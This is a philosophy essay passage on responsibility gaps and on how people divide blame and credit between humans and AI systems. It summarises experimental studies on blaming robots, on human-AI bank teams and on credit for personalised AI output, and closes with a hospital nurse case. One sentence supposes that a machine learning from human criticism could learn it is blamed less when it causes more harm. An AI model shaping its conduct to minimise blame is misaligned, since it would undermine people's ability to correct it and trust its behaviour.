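Gaps in credit sometimes mirror gaps in blame. Suppose a checker has learned that a rare pattern of blood results predicts a dangerous reaction, and it saves a patient in a way that none of its makers foresaw. If makers are not to blame for errors they could not predict, as Matthias argues, it seems to follow that they deserve no credit for successes they could not predict. The reply to Matthias also applies to credit. The makers could foresee that a well-built checker would catch some dangers they had not thought of. If they built it carefully because they wanted to protect patients, they can deserve credit for this rescue even though they did not foresee it.

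But the gap that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe comes from a lack of effort rather than a lack of control. A student who tells a chatbot exactly what essay she wants, reads the result and hands it in has plenty of control over what she submits, but she deserves little credit because she did little of the work. More control over the chatbot would not earn her more credit, whereas more control would make Matthias's operators responsible. Engineers who spend ten years building a system that they cannot fully predict lack control despite their great effort.

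Carelessness can make someone deserve blame, but not credit. A person can also take responsibility without being at fault, but credit has no equivalent. After an accident that was not her fault, the director can still take on the duty to explain and compensate. If she claimed credit for the checkers' flags after a rescue, that would not make her deserve it, and she might deserve less respect than before.

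Finally, having no one to blame usually matters more to the people affected than having no one to credit. An injured patient may need an explanation and money. A patient saved by a program may want someone to thank, but he has no complaint if there is nobody. The pharmacist whose work has become less rewarding does have a complaint, but it is about her job, not the patient's missing gratitude.

### Blaming a person, a company or a robot

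Psychologists and philosophers have also studied how people assign blame when an AI system is involved. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the United States about an agent called Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story had twelve versions. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody did. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

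Whether Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect. Stuart and Kneer measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with one factor once the other factors are set aside. For blame, it was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the kind of agent. People blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. Stuart and Kneer had expected them to blame the human most, then the company, then the robot. The kind of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the act was.

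The participants were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the human did. Stuart and Kneer let them choose more cautious wording, such as that the robot "had information", but the participants did not prefer it for the robot.

Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when its act made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. This is plausible, but the questions were only about Jarvis, so participants could not blame a human instead. The evidence for the drop is also fairly weak, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). If the effect is real, a machine that learns from human criticism might learn that it gets less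 blame when it does more harm.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four more recent studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank, which had made a mistake with loan applications. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants did not learn which member had caused the mistake. They then used sliders to rate how responsible the human member was, from 0 to 100. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged an employee.

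| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Average with an AI partner | Average with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminating against applicants | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsifying clients' finances | An employee | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | As above | Mixing up file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
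| 3 | 296 | Lending more than clients could repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminating against applicants | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | As above | Discriminating against applicants | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so most of these effects are about medium.

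In every comparison, people gave the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues found this striking because earlier research had suggested people readily blame algorithms for mistakes, and because people usually like to avoid blame. In the fourth study, however, participants still gave themselves less responsibility than they gave an employee in the same position.

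On average, people still assigned some responsibility to the AI. In the first study, the average for participants with an AI partner was just below the middle of the scale. In the second, observers assigned roughly a third of the responsibility to the AI. Answers also varied more when one member was an AI than when both were human. For the falsified records, the spread was about twice as large. Most people seem to have stayed near the middle when judging two humans, but disagreed more about what was fair when one member was an AI.

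Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what to do. In the second study, the human's responsibility rose by 12 points, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the answer they had already given. In the fourth study, people attributed much less of a mind to the AI than to a human partner, but this did not explain how they divided the responsibility. The third study tested whether participants took on more responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth, and found no sign that they did.

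In most of the studies, the sliders also forced people to divide a fixed total of responsibility, as the Shapley value does. Nyilasy and colleagues mention Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance", in which there are several candidates for responsibility instead of none. A participant who thought that the employee, the bank and the software company were all fully responsible had no way to say so. The four studies covered only failures in one kind of office work, and the researchers did not publish their plans before collecting the data, a practice called preregistration.

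These results can be reconciled with Stuart and Kneer's, whose participants judged a robot on its own. Many were willing to blame it. In the bank, a human could always take some of the machine's share of the blame. People may be fairly ready to blame a machine, but readier to blame a person working with it.

### Measuring credit as well as blame

*Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, published in 2024, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. It tested whether people judge someone differently depending on whether she uses a standard language model or a personalised one, trained further on work she wrote without AI. Participants generally gave the user more credit for beneficial text if the model was personalised. The kind of model made no significant difference to how much they blamed her for harmful text, with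 a partial exception in China.

This fits the idea that credit depends more than blame on what a person has put into her work. Someone with a personalised model may make no more effort today than anyone else, but the model draws on the skill and effort behind her earlier writing. People may also think that text in her own style expresses more of her. However, participants in the United Kingdom blamed people more for harmful text produced with any language model than for harmful text produced without one. This does not fit the simplest version of the asymmetry, on which using AI should not affect blame. Participants may have thought it careless to rely on a model.

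In a related project, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, 774 people in the United Kingdom judged identical paintings after reading different accounts of how someone had made them, such as by hand or with an AI program. Describing the program as personalised raised the credit people gave but not their ratings of the paintings' beauty. The result fits Smart's distinction between a favourable grade and praise that gives someone credit.

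### Why opinions do not settle the question

Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people may be wrong to blame machines. They think the research is still useful, because common habits of blame can come to matter morally and legally, and because engineers need to know how people will react to what they build. They add that the "court of public opinion" often decides whether someone is blameworthy. Public opinion does decide who gets blamed, but a whole community can be wrong about who deserves blame.

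Nyilasy and colleagues also think participants should have divided responsibility equally on average, since the story gave no reason to blame one member of the team more than the other. This is right for two humans. But if an AI system cannot be morally responsible, it cannot deserve half of the blame. A participant who refused to give it any might have been reasoning well, although perhaps she should have blamed the bank instead of the employee for that half. If the AI can be responsible, the shift towards the human looks more like a bias. The participants' answers therefore cannot settle whether an AI can be responsible, because we need to know that before we can say whether they made a mistake.

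People could also have understood "responsible" in different ways. Someone might have moved the slider towards the employee because she thought he had caused the error, because checking the loans was his job, or because he deserved blame, and we cannot distinguish these reasons from an average of 65.

Such experiments are more useful for predicting unfairness. If we already have good reason to think someone had little control, and we know people tend to blame a person in her position, we can take steps to protect her.

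### When a person with little control gets the blame

Nyilasy and colleagues see some good in the tendency they found, since people who feel responsible for what an AI does may prevent responsibility gaps. But they warn that employees could be blamed unfairly and suffer for it. An organisation that blames the employee may also fail to learn what was wrong with the software.

The nurse who gave the overdose when both checkers were silent could be in this position if the hospital had told her to trust them and she had no access to the records that would have revealed the error. She and her colleagues might still say that she was the one who gave the drug. A manufacturer could encourage this by saying that its program only gives advice and that a nurse always makes the final decision. If she never had a real chance to notice the error, her approval would have closed the responsibility gap only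 formally.

She could also miss out on credit. If the checkers catch every error for a year, people may say that the programs kept the patients safe and that she only followed their advice. She would then get little credit while the system worked and most of the blame when it failed. If she had done the same thing both times, it would be unfair to treat her contribution as trivial after a success and decisive after a failure, even if each judgement seemed reasonable on its own.

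Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations decide clearly who can override an AI system and when to refer a decision to someone else, and that they keep records of what the system recommended. This would help only if the nurse had real authority. A hospital that wants her to answer for the dose has to give her the information and time to question it, and must not punish her for the delay.

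Some people who work with AI systems, though, do have enough control to deserve blame. In the original case, the nurse had clear warnings from both programs that the dose was dangerous, and she could easily withhold the drug. If she had ignored the warnings and given the dose, any blame would have been for her own decision rather than for a program's failure.
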